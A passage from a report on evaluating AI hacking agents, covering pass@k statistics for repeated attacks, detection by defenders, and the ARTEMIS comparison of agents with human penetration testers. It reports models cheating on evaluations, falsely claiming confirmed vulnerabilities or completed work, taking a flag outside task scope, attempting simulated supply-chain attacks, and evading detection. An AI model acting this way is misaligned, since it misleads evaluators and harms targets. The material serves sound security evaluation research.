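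OpenAI's launch announcement portrayed Astra as far better behaved than GPT-5.6 Sol but left out the independent findings of simulated supply-chain attacks, according to Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) does describe those findings, and it warns that an absence of failures in OpenAI's alignment tests does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings. A newer model can improve on the failures its developer tested for and still behave worse in an unfamiliar situation, such as a task that seems to have no permitted solution.

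Models that are better at attacking are not necessarily harder to detect. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the security company Irregular scored GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra on separate sets of challenges. Average success in vulnerability research and exploitation rose from 85% for Sol to 100% for Astra, and in simulated network attacks from 94% to 100%. On evasion challenges, the scores were almost the same, at 51% for Sol and 52% for Astra.

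The evidence shows that more capable agents can still be reckless and are more likely to succeed when they try to cross a boundary, though it does not show that they are always more reckless than less capable ones.

### Tests with active defenders

Few published tests measure whether defenders would notice an agent. AISI's earlier ranges had no active defenders and no penalties for setting off alerts. Its newer range, Zero Energy, had endpoint protection, software that watches individual machines for malicious activity. But nobody monitored or responded to the alerts, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

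GPT-6 Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, reached the objective on Zero Energy in every completed run, so the automatic protection did not stop them. The median run took 42.6 hours for the older model and 15.4 hours for the newer one. A security team would have had many hours to notice and respond, though a company without night staff might have missed much of the faster attack. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* quotes the NCSC's deputy technology chief as saying that the results provide no evidence that a model could evade a capable security operations team.

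*The Unfair Advantage in Cyber Defense*, from the security company Alias Robotics, reports that attacking agents' success fell to between 0 and 55% when an automated defender closed ports and changed network rules during the attack. In several configurations, the defender prevented every attack. The company was promoting its own technology, and the wide range suggests that the result depends heavily on the network. The figures measure how often the defence stopped an attack, not how often or how quickly it recognised one, because closing a port can block an intruder that nobody has noticed.

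Real incidents give a few hints about what defenders can see. In the GTG-1002 campaign, Anthropic reported sustained rates of several operations per second, far faster than a person could work. In AISI's incident, an unusual network connection raised the alarm, while the maintainer of the open-source project rejected the proposed code on its merits. But someone caught these cases, so they can't show how many others went unnoticed.

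To measure detection properly, an evaluator would need a defended network with an agent attacking it during some periods and only normal activity during others. Without the attack-free periods, a detector that raises an alarm every day would look perfect. The evaluator would record when the first alert was raised, when someone first recognised it as an attack, and how far the agent had got by then. An alert that arrives an hour after the agent has copied the database counts as a detection but does not protect the data.

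## What repeated and parallel runs make up for

An agent that fails most of its runs can still break into a system, because its operator can run it again. A run may cost only a few dollars, and the operator needs only one to succeed. How much repetition helps depends on why the runs fail and on whether anyone can tell which one succeeded.

### One success or every run

The usual measure is pass@k, the probability that at least one of *k* independent runs succeeds. From *n* runs of a task, *c* of them successful, an evaluator estimates it as:

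pass@k = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* runs out of *n*, and C(*n* − *c*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* runs that all failed. The formula gives the share of possible groups of *k* runs that contain at least one success, so *k* can't be larger than *n*.

Claude Mythos Preview completed a 32-step simulated attack in 3 of 10 runs, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. The ten runs form 120 different groups of three, 35 of which contain only failures. The estimated chance that at least one of three runs succeeds (pass@3) is therefore 1 − 35/120, or about 71%.

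For a client who needs the agent to work every time, the relevant measure is pass^k, the probability that all *k* runs succeed. *τ-bench* (2024), a test of customer-service agents, introduced this measure and estimates it as C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*). In the example, only one of the 120 possible groups of three runs contains only successes, so pass^3 is 0.8%.

The estimator above is right on average, whereas taking 30% as the true success rate and calculating 1 − 0.7³, or 66%, gives too low a figure on average, as *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) explains. But three successes in ten runs are compatible with a true rate from 7% to 65% (a 95% confidence interval), which puts pass@3 between 19% and 96%. With 30 successes in 100 runs, the number of trials per model in *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (2026), the pass@3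 range would narrow to 51–78%. Many evaluations use far fewer runs, and *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) criticises researchers for reporting only the single-attempt rate, often from one run.

### Targets that never yield

The shortcut goes badly wrong when applied to an average over many targets. If each run has a 30% chance of success on every target, at least one of ten runs succeeds about 97% of the time. If each run has a 60% chance on half the targets and no chance on the other half, the average is still 30%, but at least one of ten runs succeeds at most 50% of the time.

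| Targets | One run | At least one of three | At least one of ten | All of three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All yield to 30% of runs | 30% | 66% | 97% | 3% |
| Half yield to 60%, half never | 30% | 47% | 50% | 11% |

Evaluators can avoid the mistake by estimating pass@k for each target separately and then averaging the estimates. They should also publish how many targets the agent solved in every run, in only some runs, and in none.

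The difference also affects when to stop retrying. In the mixed case, three failures lower the chance that a target can be solved at all from 50% to 6%. If every run has a 30% chance of success on every target, the fourth attempt is as likely to succeed as the first.

An attacker who doesn't care which company to break into can instead try ten randomly chosen targets once each, which gives a 97% chance of at least one success in both cases. Unsolvable targets therefore limit repeated attacks on one company much more than attacks spread across many.

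Real results fall between the two cases. In *Baselines Before Architecture*, the Codex agent with GPT-5 attempted the 104 web-hacking tasks twice. It solved 70 in each pass, 59 in both, and 81 in at least one. If the agent had the same 67% chance of solving every task, we would expect it to solve about 47 in both passes and 93 in at least one, so the second pass would have added 23 tasks instead of 11. The tasks therefore differ considerably in difficulty for this agent.

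Extra attempts help inconsistent agents most. *CWE-bench* (2026) shows this in defensive work, giving recent models four attempts at each of 250 flaw-repair tasks. GPT-6 Astra passed all four attempts on 138 tasks and had mixed results on 44. Claude Opus 5.5 passed all four on 132 and had mixed results on 66, so its pass@4, the share of tasks passed at least once in four attempts, was higher, at 79.2% to Astra's 72.8%. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash also had a higher pass@4 than Astra, although its single-attempt rate was 6.6 percentage points lower.

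The gap between succeeding at least once and succeeding every time can grow much wider over more runs. On the business tasks in *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), Kimi K3 succeeded at least once in 20 attempts on 94% of tasks, but its estimated chance of succeeding in all 20 was under 18%.

### Gains and costs in hacking tests

In *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) gave an openly available model, Qwen2.5-32B-Coder, 12 attempts at each of several hundred hacking puzzles. More attempts helped, but each one added less than the one before. On 36 puzzles from a competition for high-school students, the model solved 58% in a single run. The researchers raised this to above 80% with less than $36 of computing.

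Their most effective method had the model rewrite the task instructions after each failed run, using what had gone wrong, rather than simply try again. This made the next attempt less likely to repeat the same mistake. They also trained the model on its own successful runs. Longer training improved its single-run success rate on the practice puzzles, but its solutions became less varied and its success rate over many attempts fell. The model is now old and the puzzles easy, so these figures are weak evidence of how much repetition helps a current agent.

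*Baselines Before Architecture* gives more recent costs. The table shows the average cost of a pass over all 104 tasks, divided first by the number of tasks solved in the first pass and, separately, by the number of additional tasks solved in the second.

| Model in Codex | Solved in first pass | Added by second pass | Cost of a pass | Cost per first-pass solve | Cost per added solve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
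| GPT-5 | 70 | 11 | $27.71 | $0.40 | $2.52 |
| GPT-5.2 | 84 | 8 | $50.49 | $0.60 | $6.31 |
| GPT-5.5 | 96 | 3 | $69.53 | $0.72 | $23.18 |

The added solves are expensive partly because a second pass repeats tasks that the agent has already solved. An attacker who can recognise success would rerun only the failures. For GPT-5.5, rerunning its eight failures would cost about $28 at the average price of a failed run, or $9 for each of the three new solves. Failed runs also cost more than successful ones, because the agent keeps spending when it has not found a way in. With GPT-5.5, failed runs averaged $3.47, compared with $0.44 for successful ones.

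Repetition can make up for a simpler harness, but at a higher cost. Two passes with GPT-5 solved 81 tasks for about $55, while MAPTA, a specialised harness using the same model, solved 80 in one pass for about $21. The comparison is rough because the researchers took MAPTA's figures from its paper instead of rerunning it.

A harness can also make the agent more consistent, which reduces the need for repetition. Wang and colleagues, who combined a language model with a formal planner, ran each penetration-testing task three times. Their system succeeded in all three attempts on every task, while Claude Code did so on 75% of tasks. Their system's costs also varied much less from run to run.

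The way evaluators combine attempts can hide or reveal differences between agents. *CT0* (2026) tests models on 33 puzzles from Cybench, a public set of competition tasks. It counts a puzzle as solved if any of three attempts finds the flag, with up to $40 of spending per puzzle. The two leading models solved 28 and 27, so this score no longer separates them. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) instead averages three runs. The label "Cybench score" alone doesn't show whether a result is the best of several attempts or an average.

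### Parallel agents and mixed models

Running ten copies of an agent in parallel is faster than running them in sequence, but costs about the same. Pass@k applies to parallel runs in the same way, as long as the copies don't affect each other. It doesn't apply in the same way to agents that work together on one attack, because a supervisor's wrong conclusion can mislead all of them.

In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025) ran ARTEMIS, an agent with up to eight subagents working at once and an average of 2.8, on a live university network. One configuration used GPT-5 throughout. The other rotated five models as supervisor and used Claude Sonnet 4 for the subagents. Both submitted 11 findings, of which 55% were valid with GPT-5 alone and 82% with the mixture. Each configuration ran once and the subagents differed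 too, so the improvement may have little to do with mixing supervisors. Some configurations cost $18 an hour, so a ten-hour repeat would cost about $180, not counting the time people spend checking its findings.

XBOW's *Agents Built From Alloys* describes another way to mix models. XBOW sells an autonomous web-testing agent, and its "alloy" picks one of two models at random for each step of a single run. Both models see the same history, and each takes the other's messages for its own. The company measured how often at least one of two runs solved a task:

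| First run | Second run | At least one success |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 | Gemini 2.5 | 46.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.0 | Claude Sonnet 4.0 | 57.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.0 | Gemini 2.5 | 57.2% |
| Alloy of both | Alloy of both | 68.8% |

Running Sonnet and Gemini once each was no better than running Sonnet twice. Gemini could solve different tasks, but that only made up for its lower success rate. The alloy, which combined both models in one run, did better, probably because some tasks need several ideas and neither model easily comes up with all of them. Mixing models from the same developer gave only the average of their scores.

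These are a vendor's own results with 2025 models, and the method does not always work. SWE-bench (2025) reports a similar test on 50 programming tasks, in which GPT-5 solved 32 alone, Sonnet 4 solved 33 alone, and the two together solved 39. But GPT-5 with Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 31, one fewer than GPT-5 alone.

Runs by different models can also cover more tasks. In *CWE-bench*, Claude Opus 5.5, Muse Wonder and Gemini 4 Argon together repaired 226 of the 250 tasks, while the best of them alone repaired 198. The three models made twelve attempts per task between them and the best model made four, so running one model more often would probably have produced some of the gain.

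### More runs or longer runs

An operator with money left can start a new run or continue the current one. XBOW usually stops its agent after 80 steps. The agent still solves some tasks after that, but the company found it more efficient to start a new one without the false assumptions the old one had built up. Wei and colleagues also saw agents repeat the same command when they had more turns, a problem that a longer run does not fix.

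Some tasks can't be finished in a short run. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, about 8% of tasks were solved only when the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Five runs of 10 million tokens might never solve those tasks, even though they use as many tokens in total as one run of 50 million. AISI also found, across 78 hacking puzzles, that the fewest tokens any agent needed to solve a puzzle tended to rise with the time a human expert would take, and repeating runs shorter than that minimum achieves nothing.

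AISI recommends choosing a token limit by calculating the cost per success, a measure proposed by Irregular that divides the cost of all attempts by the number of successes. With a very low limit, hardly any runs succeed, so each success is expensive. The cost per success falls as the limit rises, then climbs again when the extra tokens mostly prolong runs that have already gone wrong. At 50 million tokens, AISI's runs cost about $10 on average and never more than $60.

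*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) points out that the cost of each success should include the work of reviewing results. If a run costs $10 and succeeds 30% of the time, each success costs about $33. If a person also spends $50 worth of time checking each run, each success costs $200.

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) compares one long run with several short ones on the same total budget. Splitting the budget worked best on questions that need no tools and worst on tasks where the agent changes an environment as it works. Long hacking engagements are much closer to the tasks where splitting worked worst, though the comparison appears to use only benchmarks outside security.

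### Shared mistakes and false findings

Repetition helps with bad luck, but not with an error that occurs in every run. If the agent's tools lack the necessary exploit, or the model always mistakes a decoy for the flag, every run will fail. On the StealthBench task that agents solved in most runs but never cleanly, Dawson and Wood found that every model used traceable or persistent infrastructure, so more attempts would mainly produce more reckless successes. But a few failures don't prove that an error occurs in every run, since even ten failures in ten runs are compatible with a true success rate as high as 26%.

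Repeated runs can also find different things. Two customers of the scanner described in *Agentic Security* rescanned unchanged code with the same model and got different numbers of findings. The paper explains that small random choices add up. If an agent makes 200 decisions and has at most a 99% chance of repeating each one, two runs will match completely at most about 13% of the time. *On the Surprising Efficacy of LLMs for Penetration-Testing* (2025) describes the same problem in research prototypes.

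*Evaluating LLMs for Real-World Web Vulnerability Detection* (2026) tested models three times on real web vulnerabilities and found that none gave consistent results. It recommends running them several times, which increases coverage but also produces more false findings.

In a hypothetical application with ten real flaws, each run has a 30% chance of finding each flaw and also reports five false ones. A single run would find about three real flaws, so 38% of its findings would be valid. Ten runs would find nearly all ten real flaws, but if the false findings differed each time, the combined list would include 50 of them and only 16% of it would be valid.

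Keeping only the findings that most runs agree on would not solve this. Each real flaw in this example has only a 5% chance of appearing in six or more of the ten runs, so the rule would discard nearly all the real flaws. It could also keep a false finding caused by a shared misunderstanding, which could appear in every run and look well confirmed.

### Targets that change between attempts

Pass@k also assumes that earlier attempts don't affect later ones. This is reasonable on a practice network that evaluators reset after each run. On a live network, a failed attempt may lock an account, crash a service or get the attacker's address blocked. Wei and colleagues call such targets stateful and treat them as allowing only one attempt.

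That is stricter than many real cases, because most failed attempts don't end an attack. Suppose each run has a 30% chance of success, a 20% chance of getting the attacker shut out for good, and a 50% chance of neither. The overall chance of success can't exceed 60%, however many runs the attacker makes, because 60% of the runs that end in either success or exclusion are successes. Without the risk of exclusion, ten runs would give a 97% chance of success. Tests on ranges that don't penalise agents for setting off alarms, such as AISI's test of Mythos Preview, therefore provide little evidence of how much repetition would help against an alert defender.

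A changed target can also favour the attacker. If an earlier run left a working account behind, the next run starts from a better position. Parts of an attack can happen away from the target. An attacker who has copied a password hash or a program can work on it as often as needed without anyone noticing. Wei and colleagues add that attackers can rehearse on a replica and save their one real attempt for the end.

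### The value of a certain check

Pass@k counts a group of runs as successful if at least one of them worked, but the operator benefits only by knowing which one. The operator can tell with almost no effort if a run returns a flag, executes a command on the target, or cracks a password that opens an account. They can then keep trying until one run succeeds and ignore the rest.

Repeated runs help less when the check is unreliable. In the next example, each run succeeds 30% of the time but always claims success. The operator runs the agent up to ten times and acts on the first result that passes the check.

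| Check | Genuine successes that pass | False claims that pass | Chance of ending with a genuine success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag | 100% | 0% | 97% |
| Good check | 90% | 10% | 78% |
| Weak check | 90% | 50% | 44% |
| No check | 100% | 100% | 30% |

Without a check, ten runs are no better than one. The problem is worse on hard targets, where operators are most tempted to repeat runs. If 5% of runs succeed, the good check cannot raise the chance of a genuine success above 32%, however many runs the operator makes. With a flag, the chance keeps rising towards 100% as the operator adds runs.

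McFadyen and colleagues measured the effect of feedback directly, though not on hacking tasks. They let models submit several answers and, in one condition, told them whether each was correct. The extra submissions added 25 percentage points on a set of difficult academic questions with this feedback, and 9 without it. Even the 9-point gain depends on counting a question as solved if any answer was correct. When the researchers counted only the first or last answer, solve rates fell on most benchmarks. According to The Decoder, AISI found that more computing helps most when agents can verify their own work, for example by testing an exploit.

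XBOW built its product around this advantage. Its agent reported 285 vulnerabilities on the bug-bounty platform HackerOne. In NYU Tandon's *An AI-driven pen tester became a top bug hunter on HackerOne*, the computer scientist leading the work credits fixed, non-AI checks for the agent's success.

Some goals have no such check. An attacker can verify a login immediately, but may not know whether stolen files are valuable. A client who wants to find every flaw can confirm each finding, but can't tell when the last one has been found. Comparing runs gives a rough idea of how many remain. If two runs each confirm ten flaws and only two are the same, many more probably remain. If nine are the same, the list may be nearly complete, or both runs may be missing the same kinds of flaw.

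## How agents' errors differ from those of human testers

Repeated runs of one agent can share a blind spot that a human tester would not have. But people also miss flaws and follow dead ends, so an agent's errors are easier to judge when professionals test the same network. The fullest comparison so far is the ARTEMIS study, which Lin and colleagues released in December 2025 and later published at ICLR, a machine-learning conference.

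### The ARTEMIS study

Lin and colleagues recruited ten security professionals, paid each of them $2,000 and asked for at least ten hours of work. The target was the live computer science network of a large research university, with about 8,000 hosts in 12 subnets. Everyone started with an ordinary student's account. The two ARTEMIS configurations, one running only GPT-5 and the other a mixture of models, ran for 16 hours, but the researchers counted only the agents' findings from the first ten.

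Each valid finding earned points for complexity and for severity. For complexity, the researchers rated how hard a flaw was to detect (*D*) and to exploit (*E*), each from 1 to 10. A tester who exploited the flaw got *D* + *E*, and one who only confirmed that it existed got *D* − 0.2*E*. Severity added 8 points for a critical flaw, 5 for high, 3 for medium, 2 for low and 1 for an informational finding. For example, a default administrator password on a Dell server was critical and rated 3 on both scales. Exploiting it earned 14 points, and only confirming it earned 10.4.

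| Rank | Tester | Submitted | Valid | Severity | Complexity | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Person 1 | 13 | 13 | 44 | 67.4 | 111.4 |
| 2 | ARTEMIS, mixed models | 11 | 9 | 54 | 41.2 | 95.2 |
| 3 | Person 2 | 8 | 8 | 45 | 45.0 | 90.0 |
| 4 | Person 4 | 13 | 13 | 64 | 21.8 | 85.8 |
| 7 | ARTEMIS, GPT-5 only | 11 | 6 | 29 | 24.2 | 53.2 |
| 8 | Person 8 | 4 | 4 | 29 | 24.0 | 53.0 |
| 11 | Codex with GPT-5 | 7 | 4 | 26 | 12.6 | 38.6 |
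| 13 | Person 7 (lowest of the ten) | 3 | 3 | 13 | 12.4 | 25.4 |
| 14 | CyAgent with Claude Sonnet 4 | 7 | 4 | 13 | 10.6 | 23.6 |
| 15 | CyAgent with GPT-5 | 5 | 4 | 12 | 7.4 | 19.4 |

The mixed configuration's second place does not depend much on the scoring formula. It also came second on severity alone, and third on either complexity or the number of valid findings. But its lead over Person 4 may be only 1.4 points, because that person's findings, as listed in the paper's appendix, add up to 72 severity points instead of 64. The GPT-5 configuration outscored five of the ten professionals, one of them by 0.2 points.

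### Invalid reports

The ten human testers made 71 submissions, of which one was invalid and one was a duplicate. Eight of the testers had no invalid or duplicate submissions. The five agent runs in the table made 41 submissions, and 14 (34%) did not count as valid.

The clearest false positive was a failed login that ARTEMIS reported as successful. It had tried default credentials and received the HTTP status code for a successful request, but the server had sent it back to the login page. A person looking at a browser would have seen the login form again.

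In other invalid reports, the agent overstated the importance of what it had found. Three of the GPT-5 configuration's five rejected submissions reported pages of a data-display application as a vulnerability because anyone could open them. Both of the mixed configuration's rejected submissions claimed unauthorised access, one to a database and one to several systems through reused credentials.

ARTEMIS had a separate module that tried to reproduce each finding before submission, but these reports got past it.

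Agents also overstated the severity of some of their valid findings. The appendix lists 23 valid findings from the two ARTEMIS runs and the two CyAgent runs. The agents rated 6 of these as more severe than the reviewers did, and 1 as less severe. The human testers overrated 7 of their 69 valid findings and underrated at least 16. The numbers are small, but a client would more often need to lower the agents' severity ratings and raise the human testers' ratings.

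### Missed flaws

Eight of the ten human testers found they could control a Windows machine through TinyPilot, a device that shows a computer's screen in a web page and passes on mouse and keyboard input. The agent ARTEMIS struggled with the graphical interface, as agents have in laboratory tests. It searched the web for known flaws in TinyPilot, reported two minor configuration mistakes and moved on.

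The researchers tested whether ARTEMIS lacked the skill by asking the GPT-5 configuration to find four flaws it had missed. They gave it five levels of hint and up to two hours at each level. It found every flaw at least once but succeeded in only 8 of the 20 trials. It found the SQL injection flaw only with the strongest hint. Lin and colleagues conclude that ARTEMIS had more trouble recognising a promising pattern than carrying out the attack.

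That conclusion fits the evidence from web-hacking tests, but each level of hint had only one trial. On TinyPilot, the agent succeeded with the medium hint and when given only the host, but failed with the strongest hint, so luck clearly played a part. The agent tended to submit more findings in the trials where it missed the target. It often left a host after finding something minor there, while the best human testers were more likely to use a first finding to get further in.

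The human testers also missed many flaws. Together they found 49, but no individual found more than 13, and most of the flaws were each found by only one or two people. One tester noted a directory server that seemed worth investigating later but never returned to it. ARTEMIS found anonymous access to a directory server and exploited it immediately. When a scan turned up something interesting, ARTEMIS could send a subagent to investigate while the main work continued, so it had less need to keep track of leads for later.

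In another case, working from the command line helped the agents. Six of the ten human testers found a flaw in a Dell server's management page. An older server had the same flaw, but modern browsers refused to load its page because its encryption was outdated, and the testers gave up. Both ARTEMIS configurations reached the page from the command line and exploited the flaw.

### Stopping early

Human testers submitted findings throughout their allotted time, but Codex reported that it was done after less than 20 minutes, and CyAgent after just under two hours. Claude Code and MAPTA refused the task, and Incalmo stalled during reconnaissance, so those three systems produced no findings.

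ARTEMIS kept working because its harness summarised the work, cleared the context and started a new session when the model reported that it was finished. In one configuration, the new session used a different supervisor model. The same GPT-5 model stopped within 20 minutes in one harness and worked for 16 hours in another. The human testers had agreed to work for at least ten hours, so their persistence was partly a condition of the study.

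Giving an agent more time may produce few additional results. In June 2025, Claude entered an invitation-only contest run by Airbnb for teams from technology companies. According to Anthropic's *cyber competitions*, Claude solved 13 of 30 challenges in the first hour and was in fourth place, but it solved only two more in the next two days and finished 39th.

### Cost and the limits of the comparison

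The often-quoted price of $18 an hour, compared with $60 for a professional, is for the GPT-5 configuration, which had 55% of its submissions accepted. The mixed configuration cost $59 an hour. Over ten hours, each valid finding cost about $30 with the GPT-5 configuration and $66 with the mixed one. A professional would have cost about $87 per valid finding over the same time, given the average of 6.9 valid findings per professional. These figures exclude the cost of checking the reports and of the staff who watched the agents.

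Lin and colleagues acknowledge that the sample is too small for adequately powered statistical tests. The models date from 2025, and each agent configuration ran once. People had four days of access, while most penetration tests last one or two weeks, so the study may have favoured whoever found easy flaws quickly. The university's IT staff knew about the test and approved flagged actions that they would normally have blocked, so the study can't show whether the agents or the people would have been caught first.

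According to the appendix, the researchers designed a second version of the harness after studying one human participant's attack on the same network. If the ranked runs used that version, they benefited somewhat from that person's work.

### How often people make the same mistakes

Nearly all of the professionals' reports were valid, but other people who report flaws can be far less accurate. cURL, the open-source project that received many AI-written reports, accepts submissions from the public. *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) says the project confirmed a vulnerability in about 15% of reports in 2024, before AI-written reports became common. Some of the rest described ordinary bugs. An agent with 55% valid submissions therefore compares poorly with the ten selected professionals but well with the public.

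Human testers can also stop too soon. Yang, Grandel and colleagues (2025), in *A Human Study of Cognitive Biases in Web Application Security*, gave students a web application with eight hidden flaws. Some showed "satisfaction of search", a term from radiology for missing a second abnormality after finding the first. These students found 25% fewer flags on average than the others. People who stop looking will find less, so the figure measures the effect of stopping early and doesn't explain why they stopped. The 17 students in the analysis also tended to keep looking for the same type of flaw, much like a fixated agent.

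AI tools can encourage this kind of repetition in people. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026) describes contestants with little expertise who went "answer shopping", repeatedly asking an AI for solutions with little success.

Data on experienced human attackers exist, but the published description does not yet give error rates. Beltz, Doty and colleagues (2025), in *Guarding Against Malicious Biased Threats (GAMBiT) Experiments*, recorded 19 or 20 skilled attackers in each of three experiments. Each person spent two eight-hour days attacking a simulated company network of about 40 machines. Two of the three experiments included false leads designed to keep people on unproductive paths. The researchers logged every keystroke, asked about progress each hour and recorded any contact with forbidden parts of the network. Running agents on the same network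 would allow a direct comparison with humans on fixation, fatigue and scope violations.

### Dead ends and changes of approach

The strongest claim for human testers is that they change course sooner than agents. Wiz Research and Irregular's *Testing AI Agents on Web Security Challenges* reports a test of Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on ten web-hacking tasks modelled on real breaches. An experienced tester had solved all ten beforehand. The models solved nine, but none solved the tenth, which required searching public code repositories for leaked credentials. The agents attacked the website and did not look elsewhere.

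In another task, someone had left a folder of uploaded files open to the internet. The agents wrote their own lists of folder names to try, and when a list lacked the word "uploads", they turned to more complex attacks and failed. An experienced tester would have found the folder quickly with a standard tool.

The same researchers, from a cloud-security company and a firm that tests AI models, also describe a real investigation. An agent received three folders found on a suspicious server and made about 500 tool calls in an hour, trying advanced attacks on them without success. A person then searched the whole server with a much larger word list, found a management page and logged in with its default password, all in about five minutes. The comparison is not fair, because the person had watched the agent fail and so knew where not to look, while the three folders had pointed the agent in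 the wrong direction. But the case does illustrate how agents can trust their starting information too much.

The table sets these results beside the other kinds of error.

| Kind of error | People | Agents | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invalid reports | 2 of 71 submissions, including a duplicate | 14 of 41 submissions, including duplicates | Measured in ARTEMIS; cURL's reports from the public were far worse |
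| Missed flaws | The best person found 13 of the 49 that people found | The best agent found 9 flaws and missed one that eight people found | Measured in ARTEMIS |
| Fatigue | Submitted throughout ten hours, but nobody tracked accuracy by the hour | Do not tire, but can lose track as the record grows | Unmeasured as a comparison |
| Persistence | Students who stopped searching found 25% fewer flags | Codex stopped within 20 minutes; another agent spent an hour on a dead end | Measured, except that the dead end is one case |
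| Business logic | One tester solved a task with a flaw in how a site handled login sessions | Three models solved it, though not in every run | One puzzle, which is too little to rank them |
| Scope | No violations in ARTEMIS | None in ARTEMIS; one agent in the Wiz and Irregular test took a flag from a database outside the task | Measured under supervision, plus one case |
| Recovery | Changed strategy after a dead end, but gave up when a browser refused a page | Varied the same method, but got past the page that people abandoned | Individual cases; "humans pivot" is a practitioners' judgment |
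| Noise | Said to probe discreetly | Said to rely on brute force | Opinion of the reviewers in *The Role of AI in Modern Penetration Testing* (2025) |

The entry on business logic is especially weak. A business logic flaw lets a user break the rules of a service, for instance by skipping payment, without any fault that a scanner would recognise. Finding one requires knowing what the service is supposed to do. Experienced people probably have an advantage, but ARTEMIS did not report results for these flaws separately. In the one related puzzle, agents succeeded in somewhere between 30% and 60% of runs.

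### Newer models and later contests

Scores have risen quickly since these tests. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) tested agents on hacking challenges they had earlier given to people using 2025 chatbots. Even technically skilled participants had almost never solved the harder challenges in eight hours. Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 solved every challenge in under an hour each, for less than $20 in total. Most of the participants were not professional testers, so the result is weak evidence of how the models would rank against ARTEMIS's ten testers.

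A person still had to step in when a process hung. One model also saved time and money by using progress that another had left on the target. An evaluator who forgets to reset a target between runs would credit the second model with the first one's work.

NeuroGrid, a public contest held in November 2025, gave the same 36 challenges to 958 human teams and 120 teams using AI agents under human oversight. According to Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers*, the AI teams solved challenges at 3.2 times the human rate overall, but at only 1.69 times among the top 5%. Fewer than half of the human teams completed a challenge, so the larger figure partly reflects the number of casual entrants. The best human team solved all 36 challenges and the best AI team solved 32, according to Help Net Security's *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI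 team*, although the leading AI teams worked three to four times faster.

At the organiser's 2026 contest, 17 of the top 25 teams brought agents, which makes it harder to compare people and agents. These contests also count flags, and a wrong flag has no consequences for the public, so the results can't show whether newer agents send fewer false reports. People supervising agents may also correct errors before anyone records them. Agents still got stuck in competition in early 2026. Include Security's *CTFs in the AI Era* (2026) describes a winning system in which a coordinating model prompts stuck agents with other agents' discoveries.

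Only about 5% of the vulnerability reports submitted to cURL in 2025 had proved genuine by early July, according to *Death by a thousand slops* (2025). By April 2026 the rate had recovered to 15 or 16%, even though reports were arriving about twice as often and almost all of them involved AI. Better models may well explain part of this, but cURL had also stopped paying for reports and threatened to ban people who wasted its time, which would discourage careless submitters whatever tools they used.

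Newer models can also still report success based only on their own assessment. In May 2026, cURL's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, described a report by a new Anthropic model that listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. *curl Removes Bug Bounties* quotes him as finding the word amusing because the AI itself had done the confirming. Smyth and colleagues likewise found that models released months after the ARTEMIS study often falsely reported that their work was complete. Newer models clearly solve more, but none of these later tests counts invalid reports and missed flaws for both agents and professionals on the same network, so there is no good measure of how much the agents' errors have changed.

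## Which limits shrink with newer models

A limit is shrinking if newer models do better than older ones on the same task with the same harness, budget and scoring. Much of the evidence so far doesn't meet this standard. For example, Kimi K2.5's stalled runs and Claude Opus 4.8's successful runs used different versions of PentestGPT.

### What can imitate or hide progress

Memorised solutions can make a newer model look better than it is. According to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, a commentary on OpenAI's launch figures, GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on *ExploitBench*, a set of known browser flaws, but 39% on a benchmark rebuilt without historical vulnerabilities. Memorisation could explain the gap, but the rebuilt benchmark's tasks may also be harder.

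Readers can also mistake the effect of a better harness for that of a better model. If Deng and colleagues had switched models when they added PentestGPT's missing documentation, readers would probably have attributed the gain to the new model.

A newer model may look better than an older one only because it got more tokens, and real progress may not show if both get too few. AISI explains that extra budget rarely changed results until late 2025, because models soon got stuck on tracking state, recovering from failures and planning far ahead. Since November 2025, recent models have made good use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger. A token cap that barely affected older models can therefore stop newer ones in the middle of an attack.

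Refusals hide skill. A more capable model with stricter safety rules may score lower than its predecessor, so AISI switches the safeguards off when it can. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused AISI's tasks, mostly ones that involved taking compiled programs apart, and the testers simply tried again a few times, as they report in AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

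Agents can also raise their scores by cheating, for instance by searching the internet for the solution or attacking the software that runs the test. Every model examined in AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* tried this. Attempt rates ranged from 7.8% of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. AISI reads the transcripts by hand and believes no undetected cheating has inflated its published results. But it reports that cheating significantly affected METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol.

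A newer model can score higher on average and still be worse at some skills. In AISI's *More compute, more capability*, newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10 to 30% of tasks, depending on the task set. To tell whether a particular weakness has shrunk, an evaluator needs to compare the models on tasks that test it.

McFadyen and colleagues come closest to meeting the standard. They compared ten models, released between April 2025 and April 2026, on 71 of AISI's hacking puzzles, with five runs per puzzle and up to 50 million tokens per run. They measured three kinds of improvement:

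- Reach is the share of puzzles that a model solves in at least two of its five runs, which rules out a single lucky success.
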